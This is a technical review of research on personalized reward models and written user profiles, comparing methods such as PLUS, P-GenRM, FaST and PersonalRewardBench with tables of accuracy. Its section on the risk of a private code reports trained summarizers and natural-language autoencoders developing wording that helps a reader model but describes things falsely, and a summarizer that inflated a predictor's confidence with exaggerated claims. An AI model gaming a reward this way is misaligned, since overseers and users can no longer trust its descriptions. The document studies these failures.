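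On UltraFeedback-P2, profiles from a fixed summarizer were nearly useless, even when GPT-4o wrote them. Training both models jointly added about ten points of accuracy and matched the accuracy reached with the true preference. On UltraFeedback-P4, joint training helped less. It beat GPT-4o's profiles by only 1.7 points, which could be chance on a test set of 2,000 pairs, and its accuracy was still more than ten points below that reached with the true preference.

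GPT-4o is a far more capable writer than a 3B model, so it probably failed on UltraFeedback-P2 because it didn't know which differences between users mattered. The simulated users differ only in whether they choose by helpfulness or by honesty. An untrained summarizer can't know this and may write about tone, length or level of detail instead. Training with the reward lets the summarizer learn which differences matter for these users. Nam and colleagues also tried adding a sentence to the prompt that lists the four qualities UltraFeedback users typically care about, which raised the accuracy of PLUS by about another point. They didn't report GPT-4o's accuracy with the same hint, so it's unclear how much of its ten-point deficit the hint would remove.

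The results with a fixed reward model are harder to interpret. Two of the three on UltraFeedback-P2 are barely above chance. The third, 42.2%, is about seven standard errors below it, so that reward model systematically picked the wrong response. These reward models seem to have been too inaccurate for any profile to help. RLPF shows that a summarizer can learn from a fixed model if that model is competent. A fairer test of joint training would first train a reward model on the preference data, then freeze it and train the summarizer against it. Nam and colleagues suggest first training the reward model on summaries from the untrained summarizer, but as a way to stabilize training.

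The Pets data shows how training changes the profiles. One PLUS profile describes a user interested in "cat behavior and properties, excluding topics related to dogs or human effects". The mention of "human effects" is puzzling, but the rest is what the reward model needs. The untrained summarizer wrote that one user likes "affectionate and playful qualities in pets", which fits both dogs and cats. It wrote that another prefers "short, factual information" and rejects detailed anecdotes. That may be true of the few sentences this user had chosen, but the simulated users in Pets choose by animal, not style. Nam and colleagues picked out these two failures to explain the errors. Profiles from the untrained summarizer still gave 96.2% accuracy on Pets, compared with 99.8% after training.

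For real people, the effect of training was small. On new conversations from PRISM participants whose other conversations were in the training data, accuracy was 61.3% with the untrained summarizer and 62.9% with the trained one. With about 1,000 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. For 308 participants who were not in the training data, the trained summarizer was less accurate than the untrained one (59.7% against 62.3%). Nam and colleagues attribute this result to PRISM being too small for the variety of its participants. The ten-point gain came from a data set with only two kinds of user and thousands of examples of each.

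### Writing criteria before giving scores

PLUS writes one profile per history and uses it for whatever the user asks next. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that what people want depends on the situation, so the same person may like brevity while driving and expressive answers in a casual chat. Their model is a generative reward model, meaning it writes an evaluation before giving its scores. It reads three of the user's past preference pairs along with the new prompt and the two responses. It then writes a persona for this situation and a list of criteria with percentage weights, rates each response from 1 to 10 on every criterion, and adds up the weighted ratings.

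For one PRISM user who asked for music recommendations, the criteria were helpfulness (30%), factuality (20%), fluency (15%), creativity, diversity and values (10% each) and safety (5%). When the same user asked whether people are responsible for their immoral actions, the list dropped creativity and diversity and added "philosophical engagement" (15%). The second evaluation also shows that scores can fail to follow from the reasoning, even when it is written out in full. According to that reasoning, this user's weight on values "jumps to 30" for ethical topics, but the weight then given to values is 5%.

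Zhang and colleagues train the model in three stages. In the first, it learns to imitate a filtered set of evaluations written by OpenAI's o3, which had access to the users' stated preferences as well as their past choices.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning, and now the model has to manage without the stated preferences. The reward has two parts:

R = 0.5 × PR + 1.0 × OR

OR, the outcome reward, is 1 if the chosen response gets the higher score and 0 otherwise. PR, the process reward, is an LLM judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the written evaluation covers the user's stated preferences. A badly formatted answer loses 0.1. If the user has stated no preferences, Zhang and colleagues have a language model infer some from the user's choices, so PR then only measures agreement with another model's guess.

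The third stage gradually adds more pairs that are difficult to judge. It drops the process reward, to leave the model freer to explore.

The training and test data come from PersonalRewardBench, the benchmark built by Ryan and colleagues. The table shows how the accuracy of the Llama 3.1 8B version grew with each stage. Standard errors are up to about 2 points on Chatbot Arena and 0.9 on PRISM.

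| Version | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B as an LLM judge, no user information | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| After imitating o3's evaluations | 66.8% | 57.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 71.1% | 63.8% |
| After training on difficult pairs | 72.7% | 65.3% |

Much of this increase comes from learning what raters like in general. An ordinary reward model of the same size, trained without any user information, reached 67.2% on Chatbot Arena and 63.3% on PRISM. The full method scored 5.5 and 2.0 points higher, about two standard errors on each. It also had a strong teacher, o3, which the ordinary reward model did not. Given the same instructions to write a persona and criteria, o3 scored 69.1% and 63.9%.

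When Zhang and colleagues left the process reward out of the second stage, accuracy fell by about one point on both data sets. When they used it *without* the outcome reward, accuracy was still higher than after the imitation stage, by 2.3 points on Chatbot Arena and 3.9 on PRISM. Learning to recover what users say they want therefore helps the model predict what they choose, even if correct predictions earn no reward. This fits with the researchers' preliminary test, in which o3 was somewhat better at judging PRISM responses when its prompt described the user's preferences.

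Zhang and colleagues varied the number of past pairs on Chatbot Arena and found an accuracy of 59.8% with one pair, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. They explain the jump from two pairs to three by saying that it takes three choices to see whether a user is consistent. But that doesn't easily explain why, with one or two pairs, the model did worse than the ordinary reward model, which had no user information. A model that has learned what people generally like should be able to fall back on that when it knows little about the user, and this one apparently could not.

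### Borrowing from similar users

Zhang and colleagues also improved the trained model's predictions by using more computation for each one. The model can write several evaluations of the same pair, each with its own persona and criteria, and average the scores. Averaging reduces the effect of wrong guesses in any single persona.

The method can also use other people's preferences. Zhang and colleagues convert the written preference analyses into vectors and sort them into 50 clusters, each with a center called a prototype. They then adjust the prototypes to help predict the choices of the users in each cluster. At test time, the method finds the prototype nearest to the current user and selects the users around it who are most similar to the current user. The model scores the two responses as each of these users might, and adds the average of those scores to the average from the current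 user's own evaluations.

| Own evaluations | Similar users | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 16 | 0 | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 32 | 0 | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 | 8 | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 | 16 | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 0 | 8 | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Sixteen evaluations and eight similar users gave the best result, about three points above a single evaluation. But 32 evaluations without any similar users did almost as well, and the difference is much smaller than the standard errors. Using similar users mainly reduces computation, from 32 evaluations to 24. Similar users alone were a poor substitute for the user's own history, and with 16 of them, accuracy was slightly lower than with no averaging. The additional eight are by definition less similar to the user, and the formula gives the group's average the same weight regardless of the group's size.

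Zhang and colleagues also tested P-GenRM on LaMP-QA, a benchmark it had not trained on. The task was to rank six language models in each of three subject areas by how well their answers suited the users. The correct rankings came from three language models with access to what each user wanted, two of which were also among the six being ranked. P-GenRM's rankings had an average correlation of 0.638 with the correct ones, against 0.619 for Qwen3-235B, a much larger model without this training. With only six models in each ranking, this is the smallest possible lead, equivalent to swapping two neighboring models in one of the three rankings.

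### The risk of a private code

In PLUS, the reward model learns to make predictions from whatever the summarizer writes. Training could therefore produce wording that helps the reward model predict choices but doesn't describe the user.

The loss itself does nothing to prevent this. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, study a related method, which trains a summarizer for a chatbot instead of a reward model. They show that a loss of this kind splits into three parts:

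loss = error of the model that reads the profile + constant − information in the profile about the user's choice

If we swapped the words "helpfulness" and "honesty" in every UltraFeedback-P2 profile, the profiles would contain just as much information as before. A reward model trained on the swapped versions could make the same predictions with the same loss, but every profile that had been true would now be false. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their objective doesn't rule out summaries tailored to one particular chatbot.

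Other parts of the training do favor ordinary English. Both models start as language models that have learned the usual meanings of words, so a true description is useful from the first round, whereas a code would have to develop during training. A KL penalty also keeps the summarizer's wording close to what it was before training. But Nam and colleagues found that a much weaker penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, worked better on Pets and PRISM, and this allows the wording to drift further.

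The best evidence that joint training can produce a private code comes from work on a different problem, natural-language autoencoders. These are pairs of language models trained together: a writer describes an AI model's internal state in English, and a reader tries to reconstruct that state from the description. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested such pairs in an artificial setting where the researchers knew which statements were true. The pairs consistently developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. Two natural changes to the training failed to prevent this. One rewarded the writer for well-grounded statements, but the score rose only because the measure ended up counting different sentences.

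A code need not be entirely private. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Anurin (2026) found that another model's reader could still use one model's descriptions, though 20 to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning was lost. The descriptions also relied heavily on made-up quotations. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that results on every test improved early in training, but some got worse again with prolonged training. This suggests that more training isn't always better for the reader, even if the reward keeps rising.

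These findings may not carry over to user profiles. A language model's internal state consists of thousands of numbers, so there is a lot to gain from packing extra information into odd wording. A profile for UltraFeedback-P2 only has to convey which of two groups the user belongs to. There is less reason to invent a code, but one would also be very easy to set up, since any two phrases would work if the summarizer used them consistently. Matching the accuracy of the true preference therefore shows that PLUS profiles identify the user's group, but not that they describe it correctly.

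The Pets dataset provides better evidence that the words keep their meaning. Nam and colleagues trained PLUS on users who prefer cats or dogs and tested it on users who prefer rabbits or birds. It predicted 93.7% of the choices correctly. If the two models had only learned arbitrary codes for cat and dog people, they would have had no code for rabbit people. However, the untrained summarizer also reached 85.8% on this test, and both figures are uncertain by about ten points. Naming an animal is also easier than explaining how a helpful answer differs from an honest one.

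Two direct tests of whether the profiles are nothing but a code would be to give them to a model that was not involved in the training, or to paraphrase them and check whether the reward model remains as accurate. Nam and colleagues gave PLUS profiles of PRISM users to GPT-4 models, whose predictions mostly improved, which would be surprising if the profiles were only a code. However, joint training had added less than two points on PRISM. They report no such test for UltraFeedback-P2, where joint training had added ten points.

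### Keeping the reader fixed

The predictor, Gemini, stayed fixed during training, so it and the summarizer couldn't develop a code together. The summarizer could still learn wording that happened to work on Gemini in particular, so Wu and colleagues gave the finished summaries to a different predictor, PaLM-2 S. Training still raised accuracy from 57.8% to 67.4% on films and from 68.9% to 73.4% on books. Most of what the summarizer had learned was evidently not specific to Gemini.

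As a compromise, Chen and colleagues first train the summarizer with a fixed chatbot and then, optionally, train the chatbot on the finished summaries. In one data set, simulated users each wanted scientific explanations at one of five educational levels. Summaries from an untrained summarizer shifted the chatbot's probabilities toward the preferred response in 55.6% of pairs. Training the summarizer raised this to 71.5%, and training the chatbot as well raised it to 80.1%. The summaries also shrank from 536 tokens to 53. But because the chatbot is fixed while the summarizer is trained, the summarizer may learn to leave out information that only a trained chatbot could use.

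Chen and colleagues also checked that the summaries hadn't turned into gibberish, and found that 99.8% of the tokens were common English words. A code made of common words would pass that check too. The summaries also helped most of the other chatbots the team tried, which is better evidence that they aren't written in code.

A summarizer can learn to influence the prediction instead of describing the person, even when the model that reads its summaries is fixed. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a summarizer on LinkedIn data to help a fixed model predict whether a member would apply for a job. In one version, the reward increased with the fixed model's confidence in the right answer. The resulting summary of a system administrator called the member "highly relevant to any job description"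 in three fields and described the relevance score as "extremely high". An LLM judge, whose assessment human annotators verified, scored this version's summaries at 84.7% for factual accuracy, compared with 89.5% for summaries from a version whose reward depended only on whether the answer was right.

The reward in PLUS also depends on confidence, but a sentence that recommends everything wouldn't increase it, because it would raise the scores of both responses. A sentence such as "prefers accurate, well-organized answers" is a bigger concern, because it favors the better response for almost any user. A reward model trained on preference data has already learned to favor better responses, but a fixed one may not have, so such a sentence could improve its predictions without containing anything specific to the person.

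## Should a profile be split into separate statements about attributes?

When a profile is written as continuous prose, a sentence such as "prefers accurate, well-organized answers" is hard to test on its own. The reward model takes the whole profile as input, so researchers can't tell from the model's accuracy which sentences helped. If the profile is instead a list of statements such as "prefers short answers", "wants sources" and "likes a warm tone", researchers can score responses on each attribute, weight it, check it against the user's choices and delete it without rewriting the rest. But a list usually leaves out how its statements fit together. For example, splitting "wants sources, but would rather have a quick answer" into "wants sources" and "prefers short answers" loses which of the two matters more to the user.

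### Splitting a compound preference

PREDICT, which infers a writer's preferences by imitating their emails, includes a step that splits compound preferences into separate ones. In one example from Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, the inferred preference is to write as if the events could happen, with emojis interspersed. A language model splits this into a preference for conditional expressions and a preference for emojis. The split matters most for validation. If a user's other emails contain emojis but no conditionals, a checker has to keep or drop the whole compound preference, and either choice is half wrong. Separate preferences are also easier to edit, and they can be recombined to describe users who share only some of them.

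Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues ran PREDICT without the split to see what it adds. The table shows output quality on the same scale as before, from 0 (no list) to 100 (the true list), with the standard deviation between runs. Similarity to the true preferences measures how close the wording is, with a maximum of 1.

| | Quality, summaries | Quality, emails | Similarity, summaries | Similarity, emails |
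|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compound preferences | 73 ± 4 | 74 ± 10 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Split preferences | 72 ± 2 | 75 ± 3 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

Splitting didn't improve the writing on average, but it made the results more consistent. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues suspect that an error in a compound preference is harder to isolate, so PREDICT either keeps the error or discards the whole preference with it. Splitting also made the inferred preferences more similar to the true ones, but this may be partly because the true preferences in this test were also written as lists of short items.

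Some preferences also lose meaning when they are split into attributes. When a simulated user wanted summaries in the style of a tweet, PREDICT often inferred preferences for hashtags, playful emojis and attention-grabbing phrasing. Each of these is relevant, but even together they don't specify that the summary should read like a tweet.

### Fitting a weight to each attribute

PREDICT either keeps a preference or drops it. Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025), in *FaST*, give each attribute a number for how much it matters to a user. Everyone answers the same questionnaire, choosing one of three or four responses to each question. FaST then builds a reward model in three steps:

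1. GPT-4o reads the questionnaire and names 20 attributes on which the responses differ, with a description of the lowest and highest score for each. It doesn't see anyone's choices.
2. A small language model scores every response from 1 to 5 on every attribute. FaST averages over the scores the model considers possible, so 45% on a 3 and 55% on a 4 gives 3.55.
3. FaST fits 20 weights for each user, choosing those that make the user's recorded choices most probable.

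The reward is the weighted sum of the attribute scores φ, and the probability of a choice depends on how the rewards compare:

R(r) = w₁φ₁(r) + w₂φ₂(r) + … + w₂₀φ₂₀(r)

p(user chooses r) = exp(R(r)) / Σₖ exp(R(rₖ))

The sum runs over all the available responses. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The fitting problem is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

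Thonet and colleagues built two data sets in which GPT-4o made all the choices. In DnD, ten fantasy characters each choose one of three actions in 129 situations. In ELIP, eight users each choose one of four answers to 100 questions. The ELIP users cover every combination of three tastes: child-friendly or expert, concise or detailed, humorous or impersonal. The table shows accuracy on unseen questions after learning from 64 choices per user on DnD and 50 on ELIP, with Phi-4-Mini as the underlying model.

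| Method | DnD | ELIP |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| Prompted model that reads all the choices and first describes the user | 43.7% | 37.5% |
| Reward model trained separately for each user | 63.9% | 72.0% |
| FaST | 69.4% | 75.3% |

The separately trained reward models got 96.0% and 99.6% of their training choices right, so they had largely memorized them. FaST has only 20 adjustable numbers, too few to memorize its training choices. It also fitted all eight ELIP users in about 7 seconds on an ordinary processor, whereas training the reward models took 50 minutes on a data-center chip. However, FaST's accuracy advantage depends on which model does the scoring. With Llama 3.2 3B instead of Phi-4-Mini, FaST led the trained reward models by only 1.3 points on DnD and 0.1 on ELIP. The prompted model's poor result isn't strong evidence against written descriptions, because the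 model was small and had to answer with the number of a response, a format that Thonet and colleagues think suited it badly.

One of their ablations set each weight to the average score of the responses the user had chosen, instead of fitting the weights, and accuracy fell to 42.8% on DnD and 38.9% on ELIP. If most of the available responses are precise, the chosen ones will be precise, but so will the rejected ones. A profile that describes what the chosen responses have in common can therefore be accurate but useless for predicting a choice.

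The list of 20 attributes for ELIP also leaves out length, although half of the users want concise answers and half want detailed ones. The nearest attribute is "precision", which covers how precise and detailed an explanation is. The list does include biological focus, mechanical focus and evolutionary perspective, which have more to do with the questions than with users' tastes. FaST can partly compensate by weighting attributes that tend to go with length, but no statement drawn from those weights would show the user that the model has inferred a preference for short answers. Doubling the list to 40 attributes didn't raise accuracy.

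### Six choices and four attributes

This invented example shows how choices become weights and then statements. A user has made six choices, each between two responses. A language model has scored both responses in each pair on length, number of sources, warmth and caution. The chosen response's score is listed first.

| Choice | Length | Sources | Warmth | Caution | Fitted probability of this choice |
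|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 v 3 | 4 v 2 | 3 v 3 | 3 v 3 | 92% |
| 2 | 4 v 2 | 3 v 1 | 2 v 3 | 2 v 2 | 82% |
| 3 | 4 v 3 | 3 v 2 | 3 v 3 | 4 v 3 | 77% |
| 4 | 3 v 2 | 2 v 1 | 2 v 2 | 2 v 3 | 77% |
| 5 | 2 v 3 | 1 v 2 | 5 v 3 | 3 v 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 3 v 3 | 2 v 2 | 4 v 3 | 3 v 3 | 70% |

For each pair, subtract the rejected response's scores from the chosen one's. In choice 2 this gives +2, +2, −1 and 0. Multiplying each difference by the weight for that attribute and adding up the results gives d, the chosen response's lead. The fit then looks for the weights that minimize

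Σ −log σ(dᵢ) + ½(w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + w₄²)

The first part is the usual Bradley-Terry loss over the six choices, and the second penalizes large weights. Without the penalty, no set of weights would minimize the loss. Weights of 0.5 for length, 0.5 for sources and 1 for warmth already give the chosen response the higher score in all six pairs, and multiplying them by ten or a hundred makes those choices even more probable. FaST's formula has no penalty. With 50 or 64 choices it should seldom need one, since its fitted weights got only 75 to 81% of the training choices right. With a history of 5 to 15 pairs, the penalty has a large effect on the fitted weights.

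The fitted weights are 0.60 for length, 0.60 for sources, 0.87 for warmth and 0 for caution. In words, the user likes a warm tone, prefers long answers and wants sources. The profile leaves out caution because choices 3 and 4 cancel each other out. The user may not care about caution. But if choice 3 was about medicines and choice 4 about films, the user may want caution very much in one case and dislike it in the other.

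The user's choices also don't determine the two weights of 0.60 individually. In all six pairs, the difference in sources equals the difference in length, so the lead depends only on the sum of the two weights, 1.21. The choices would be equally probable if either attribute had a weight of 1.21 and the other had a weight of zero. The penalty produces the even split because that split has the smallest sum of squares.

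This matters when the longer answer has weaker sourcing. Suppose the next pair is a long answer without sources (length 5, sources 1) and a shorter one with sources (3 and 3), equally warm. The model gives the long answer a 92% chance of being chosen if all the weight is on length, 8% if it is all on sources, and 50% if it is split evenly. One or two choices between pairs like this would help a lot to show which weighting is right, while a hundred more like the first six wouldn't settle it.

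Testing the statements one at a time doesn't reveal the problem. If we delete either "prefers long answers" or "wants sources" and leave the other weights as they are, the model still predicts all six choices correctly, so each statement looks unnecessary. If we delete both, the model gets choice 2 wrong and gives each option a 50% chance in choices 1, 3 and 4.

Something similar may have happened in FaST. Grog, one of the DnD characters, is a half-orc barbarian who acts on impulse and ignores rules. His weights for direct action (+0.26), physical exertion (+0.27) and self-preservation (−0.21) fit him well. But his largest weight, +0.35, is for risk assessment, which GPT-4o defined as evaluating or mitigating potential dangers, while his weight for caution is −0.18. Written as statements, these two weights would describe someone who likes to weigh risks and dislikes being careful. The two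 attributes probably overlap, so one weight partly offsets the other. Or the small scoring model may have scored any dangerous action highly on risk assessment. In either case the weights can predict well, but someone reading the statements would get a false picture of Grog.

A longer list also makes it more likely that some statement will look accurate by chance. If 20 statements that are no better than guessing each predict all four of a user's validation pairs, on average about one of them will get all four right.

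### A list of principles is not yet a rule

Inverse Constitutional AI extracts principles from preference pairs as separate statements without numerical weights. Findeis and colleagues tried the method on two Chatbot Arena users, with 9 and 12 recorded choices, and extracted three principles for each. Each list helped a language model reproduce the choices of the user it came from but didn't work well for the other user's choices. They had too few choices to set any aside for testing, so the result doesn't show whether the lists would predict new choices. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) adds that weak principles, which fit only the pair they came from, can remain in later steps and displace better ones.

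Even a good list of principles can produce different predictions depending on how it is applied. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, compared two ways of applying the same lists. In one, an LLM judge read the list and picked a response. The other counted each principle as one vote and picked the response with the majority. Across three data sets and six sets of language models, the two procedures agreed on only 73% of the pairs. The judge was right more often, 64.5% of the time against 60.7% for the vote. Both used the same principles, so the judge must have added something, such as a weighting of the principles or a general standard for good answers. When an LLM judge predicts well with a written profile, the accuracy therefore isn't due to the profile alone.

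Clifford and colleagues narrowed the gap by discarding principles that seldom applied or predicted badly and having a language model rewrite the mediocre ones, using examples where they had failed. Agreement between judge and vote rose to 78%, and the vote's accuracy rose to 64.6%, close to the judge's 65.5%. But different language models still applied the same principle differently. When two models both marked a principle as relevant to a pair, their labels for which response it favored matched about 73% of the time. For a single model run twice, the figure was about 81%. These lists of principles described whole data sets, and Clifford and colleagues didn't test lists for individual users.

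Weights are one way to settle conflicts between statements. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) has a language model compare the criteria in a grading scheme two at a time and derives weights from its answers. This improved accuracy on preference pairs by up to 5.79% over equal weights. The weights are the same for every user. Learning a rule from the data does not always help. Clifford and colleagues fitted decision trees to the principles' votes, but the trees did no better than counting the votes.

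A weighted sum also assumes that every extra point on an attribute counts the same, though a reader may want two sources and find ten annoying. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves that assuming this linear form when people's preferences don't have it can lead to wrong conclusions about what they prefer and which criteria matter most to them.

### What holds from one conversation to the next

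A fixed weight also assumes that an attribute matters equally in every conversation. In *EpiPersona*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) try to separate a user's lasting traits from what is specific to a single conversation, or "episode". They class character, values and social identity as stable, and preferred style and immediate intent as changeable.

EpiPersona stores the stable part as vectors rather than text. For each past choice, a language model reads the conversation and both responses, with an instruction to find the lasting preference behind the choice, and outputs a vector. The method then replaces this vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, a set of learned vectors that all users share (256 for PRISM and 64 for Chatbot Arena). Because many users' choices share a limited number of entries, details of a particular conversation should tend to drop out. Each user is then represented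 by a set of codebook entries. For a new conversation, another trained model reads these entries together with the conversation and writes a description of what the user wants there, covering both the stable and the changeable categories. An LLM judge uses the description to predict the choice.

On PRISM, with users who were not in the training data, the judge was right 59.4% of the time with these descriptions and 56.3% without any. With SynthesizeMe's profiles, which stay the same for every conversation, it was right 57.2% of the time. Each figure has a margin of about 1.3 points. On Chatbot Arena the margins are about 4 points, too wide to separate the methods. When the new conversation was unlike the user's earlier ones, accuracy dropped by 4 points for EpiPersona, 14 for SynthesizeMe, and 18 for another method that writes fixed profiles. This suggests that fixed profiles contain much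 that applies only to the subjects the user talked about before.

The split alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues also had language models write the stable traits as text and then use that text to infer the user's wishes for each new conversation. Compared with using the stable text on its own, adding this second step lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 57.1% on PRISM and from 64.1% to 61.0% on Chatbot Arena. The advantage must come from another part of the system, perhaps from training on thousands of other people's choices.

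The researchers set the categories of stable and changeable attributes in a prompt rather than deriving them from the data, and "prefers short answers" could fit either category. The prompt treats style as changeable, but the paper's opening example treats a liking for concise answers as the sign of an efficiency-driven persona. Testing whether a particular user has a lasting preference for brevity would require their choices between short and long answers in several different conversations.

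P-GenRM writes new criteria and weights for every prompt, which avoids the question of whether to split a profile. Its developers, Zhang and colleagues, found that this approach helps even without training. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote a persona and criteria first, it predicted 62.2% of choices on Chatbot Arena and 58.3% on PRISM, about six points more on each than when it judged the responses directly with no user information. But a criterion that exists for only one prompt is hard to check against the user's other choices.

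Strict checking has the opposite fault, because it can let through statements that fit nearly any competent writer. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes PARL, which learns a personal rubric, or grading scheme, from texts a user has written. Each line of the rubric covers a single attribute, and a new text's score is the share of lines it satisfies. PARL checks every line against the user's texts and, at the strictest setting, keeps only the lines that all of them satisfy. This check is easier to pass than it sounds, because the same texts suggested the lines. To avoid generic lines, PARL also trains the rubric writer to produce lines on which the user's own text outscores other models' imitations.

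If someone writes briefly except about code, a single long text about code would contradict the line "is brief", and PARL would delete that line. FaST would average the two habits into one middling weight. It could instead use a separate weight for each attribute in each kind of conversation, but 20 attributes and five kinds of conversation would require 100 weights, far too many to fit from 5 to 15 choices.

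The better solution is to split the profile but let each statement keep its condition, such as "prefers short answers, except about code". Inverse Constitutional AI already allows for statements that apply to only some pairs by including a "not relevant" vote. A checker can test the rule and its exception separately, but it needs choices about code as well as choices about other topics, and a user with only a handful of recorded choices may never have asked about code.

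## How much of a rater's choice is individual taste rather than shared judgment of quality?

A profile improves a reward model's predictions only where the user departs from what most people would choose, because the model has already learned common preferences from other people's choices. The statement "values clear, accurate answers" may correctly predict every choice in a user's history and still add nothing to the model's predictions. How much profiles can help therefore depends on how often individual taste decides a choice, rather than chance or a judgment of quality that most raters share.

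### Two pairs in numbers

Write the reward of response A for user u as a sum of two parts:

r_u(A) = q(A) + t_u(A)

Here q is shared quality, the average reward over all users, and t_u is individual taste, the stable amount by which this user's reward departs from that average. "Quality" means whatever most raters reward, which may include length or a confident tone as well as accuracy. Noise comes in when the user chooses. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that the user picks A over B is

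p = σ(Δq + Δt_u)

where Δq is A's lead in shared quality and Δt_u is its lead in this user's taste. Even someone whose tastes never change will therefore pick the lower-scoring response some of the time.

An invented user who likes short answers compares two pairs of responses. In the accuracy pair, A is correct but three paragraphs long, while B is a single sentence that is factually wrong. In the length pair, both responses are correct and make the same point, but A is long and B is only two lines.

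| Pair | Δq | Δt_u | Chance that this user picks A | Prediction from shared quality alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy pair | +3.0 | −0.5 | 92% | 95% |
| Length pair | +0.2 | −1.5 | 21% | 55% |

On the accuracy pair, a model predicts A with or without information about the user's taste. On the length pair, a model of shared quality alone narrowly favors A, but adding the taste term switches its prediction to B and raises the share of correct predictions from 21% to 79%.

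The overall benefit of the taste term depends on the mix of pairs. If half of a user's pairs are like the accuracy pair and half are like the length pair, the term raises accuracy from 57% to 85%. If nine out of ten are like the accuracy pair, it raises accuracy only from 85% to 91%.

The statement "values clear, accurate answers" correctly predicts the user's choice in the accuracy pair, so a method that tests profiles on the user's other choices will keep it. But q already gives A a three-point lead in that pair, and the statement doesn't help predict the choice in the length pair.

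A profile that compares the rater with other people would be more informative. For example, the profile "Cares more about accuracy than most people do, and will put up with a dull answer to get it" makes a different prediction from q whenever the more accurate response is also the duller one. The profile writer in SynthesizeMe isn't instructed to make such comparisons and sees only one person's choices.

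### Reward models without user information

The most informative comparison comes from PersonalRewardBench. Ryan and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on data from Chatbot Arena and from PRISM, then trained them again with SynthesizeMe's profiles in the input. The table gives held-out accuracy in percent for Llama models of three sizes.

| Reward model's input | Arena, 3B | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
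|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No user information | 69.0 | 68.3 | 71.5 | 61.7 | 64.3 | 63.5 |
| Profile | 69.0 | 67.3 | 72.2 | 61.5 | 63.1 | 64.0 |
| Profile and in-context examples | 66.5 | 69.7 | 72.2 | 61.2 | 62.7 | 63.4 |

The 95% margins are more than ±5 points on Chatbot Arena and about ±1.7 on PRISM, so none of the changes can be distinguished from chance. The Arena percentages are all consistent with a test set of 284 pairs, which would mean the profile raised the 70B model's correct predictions from 203 to 205. Averaged over the three model sizes, adding the profile alone lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on Chatbot Arena and 0.3 on PRISM.

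Without any user information, these reward models also beat every personalized LLM judge that Ryan and colleagues tested. The best of those judges reached 66.7% on Chatbot Arena and 58.9% on PRISM.

Zhang and colleagues, who developed P-GenRM, repeated the comparison with their own training runs. With SynthesizeMe's prompts, the 8B reward model's accuracy rose 2.6 points on Chatbot Arena and fell 0.4 on PRISM, while the 70B model's rose 0.9 on Chatbot Arena and 0.3 on PRISM. Each accuracy has a standard error of around 2 points on Chatbot Arena and less than 1 on PRISM, so these results again show no clear effect.

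Training data gave the reward models a large advantage over the judges. Ryan and colleagues trained the reward models on about 23,000 examples from Chatbot Arena and 43,500 from PRISM, which was all the data except the test users' final pairs. These examples came from the same groups of people and the same chatbots as the test pairs. A developer without such a collection of votes can't train a reward model like this, and Ryan and colleagues recommend SynthesizeMe mainly for use with judges.

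The training data also included the test users' own earlier choices, mixed anonymously with everyone else's, so a reward model might have learned something about a user's favorite subjects. This can't explain much of the result on PRISM. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) trained a single 7B reward model on the choices of 1,113 PRISM participants, and it predicted 64.0% of the choices of 278 others.

The profiles may still contain information about taste. Many users in the training data had made too few choices for a profile, so only 18% of the Chatbot Arena training examples came with SynthesizeMe's prompts, compared with 59% on PRISM. A reward model that rarely receives a profile in training has little chance to learn how to use one. The Arena test set is also so small that a real gain of three points could easily go undetected. P-GenRM also beat the ordinary 8B reward model on both data sets, though with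 help from a stronger teacher.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much better a capable judge, o3, predicts PRISM participants' choices when given what they said about themselves. On a sample of choices, o3 was right 62.4% of the time without user information. Accuracy rose to 63.3% with demographic details, 63.2% with the participant's self-description, 64.2% with their stated wishes for how an AI should respond, and 64.0% with a persona inferred from past choices. It reached 66.2% when the prompt combined the persona, the stated wishes and the participant's weights for qualities such as factuality and creativity. Taste therefore seems to matter on PRISM, but the best available description of it raised accuracy by less than four percentage points.

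### The contested-pair filter

All the PersonalRewardBench results come from preference pairs chosen to make personalization matter. Ryan and colleagues selected them with three filters, and the table shows how many pairs remained after each.

| Pairs remaining | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 33,000 | 68,371 |
| From users with at least five pairs | 10,092 | 52,580 |
| Where reasonable people could disagree | 3,927 | 26,663 |
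| Where LLM judges disagree | 1,338 | 16,705 |

GPT-4o-mini applied the second filter, following written criteria. It removed requests such as sorting a list of numbers, and agreed with the researchers' labels on 83% of test examples. For the last filter, five language models judged every remaining pair, once in each order. Ryan and colleagues dropped a pair if all five agreed, which removed two-thirds of the remaining Chatbot Arena pairs and over a third of those from PRISM.

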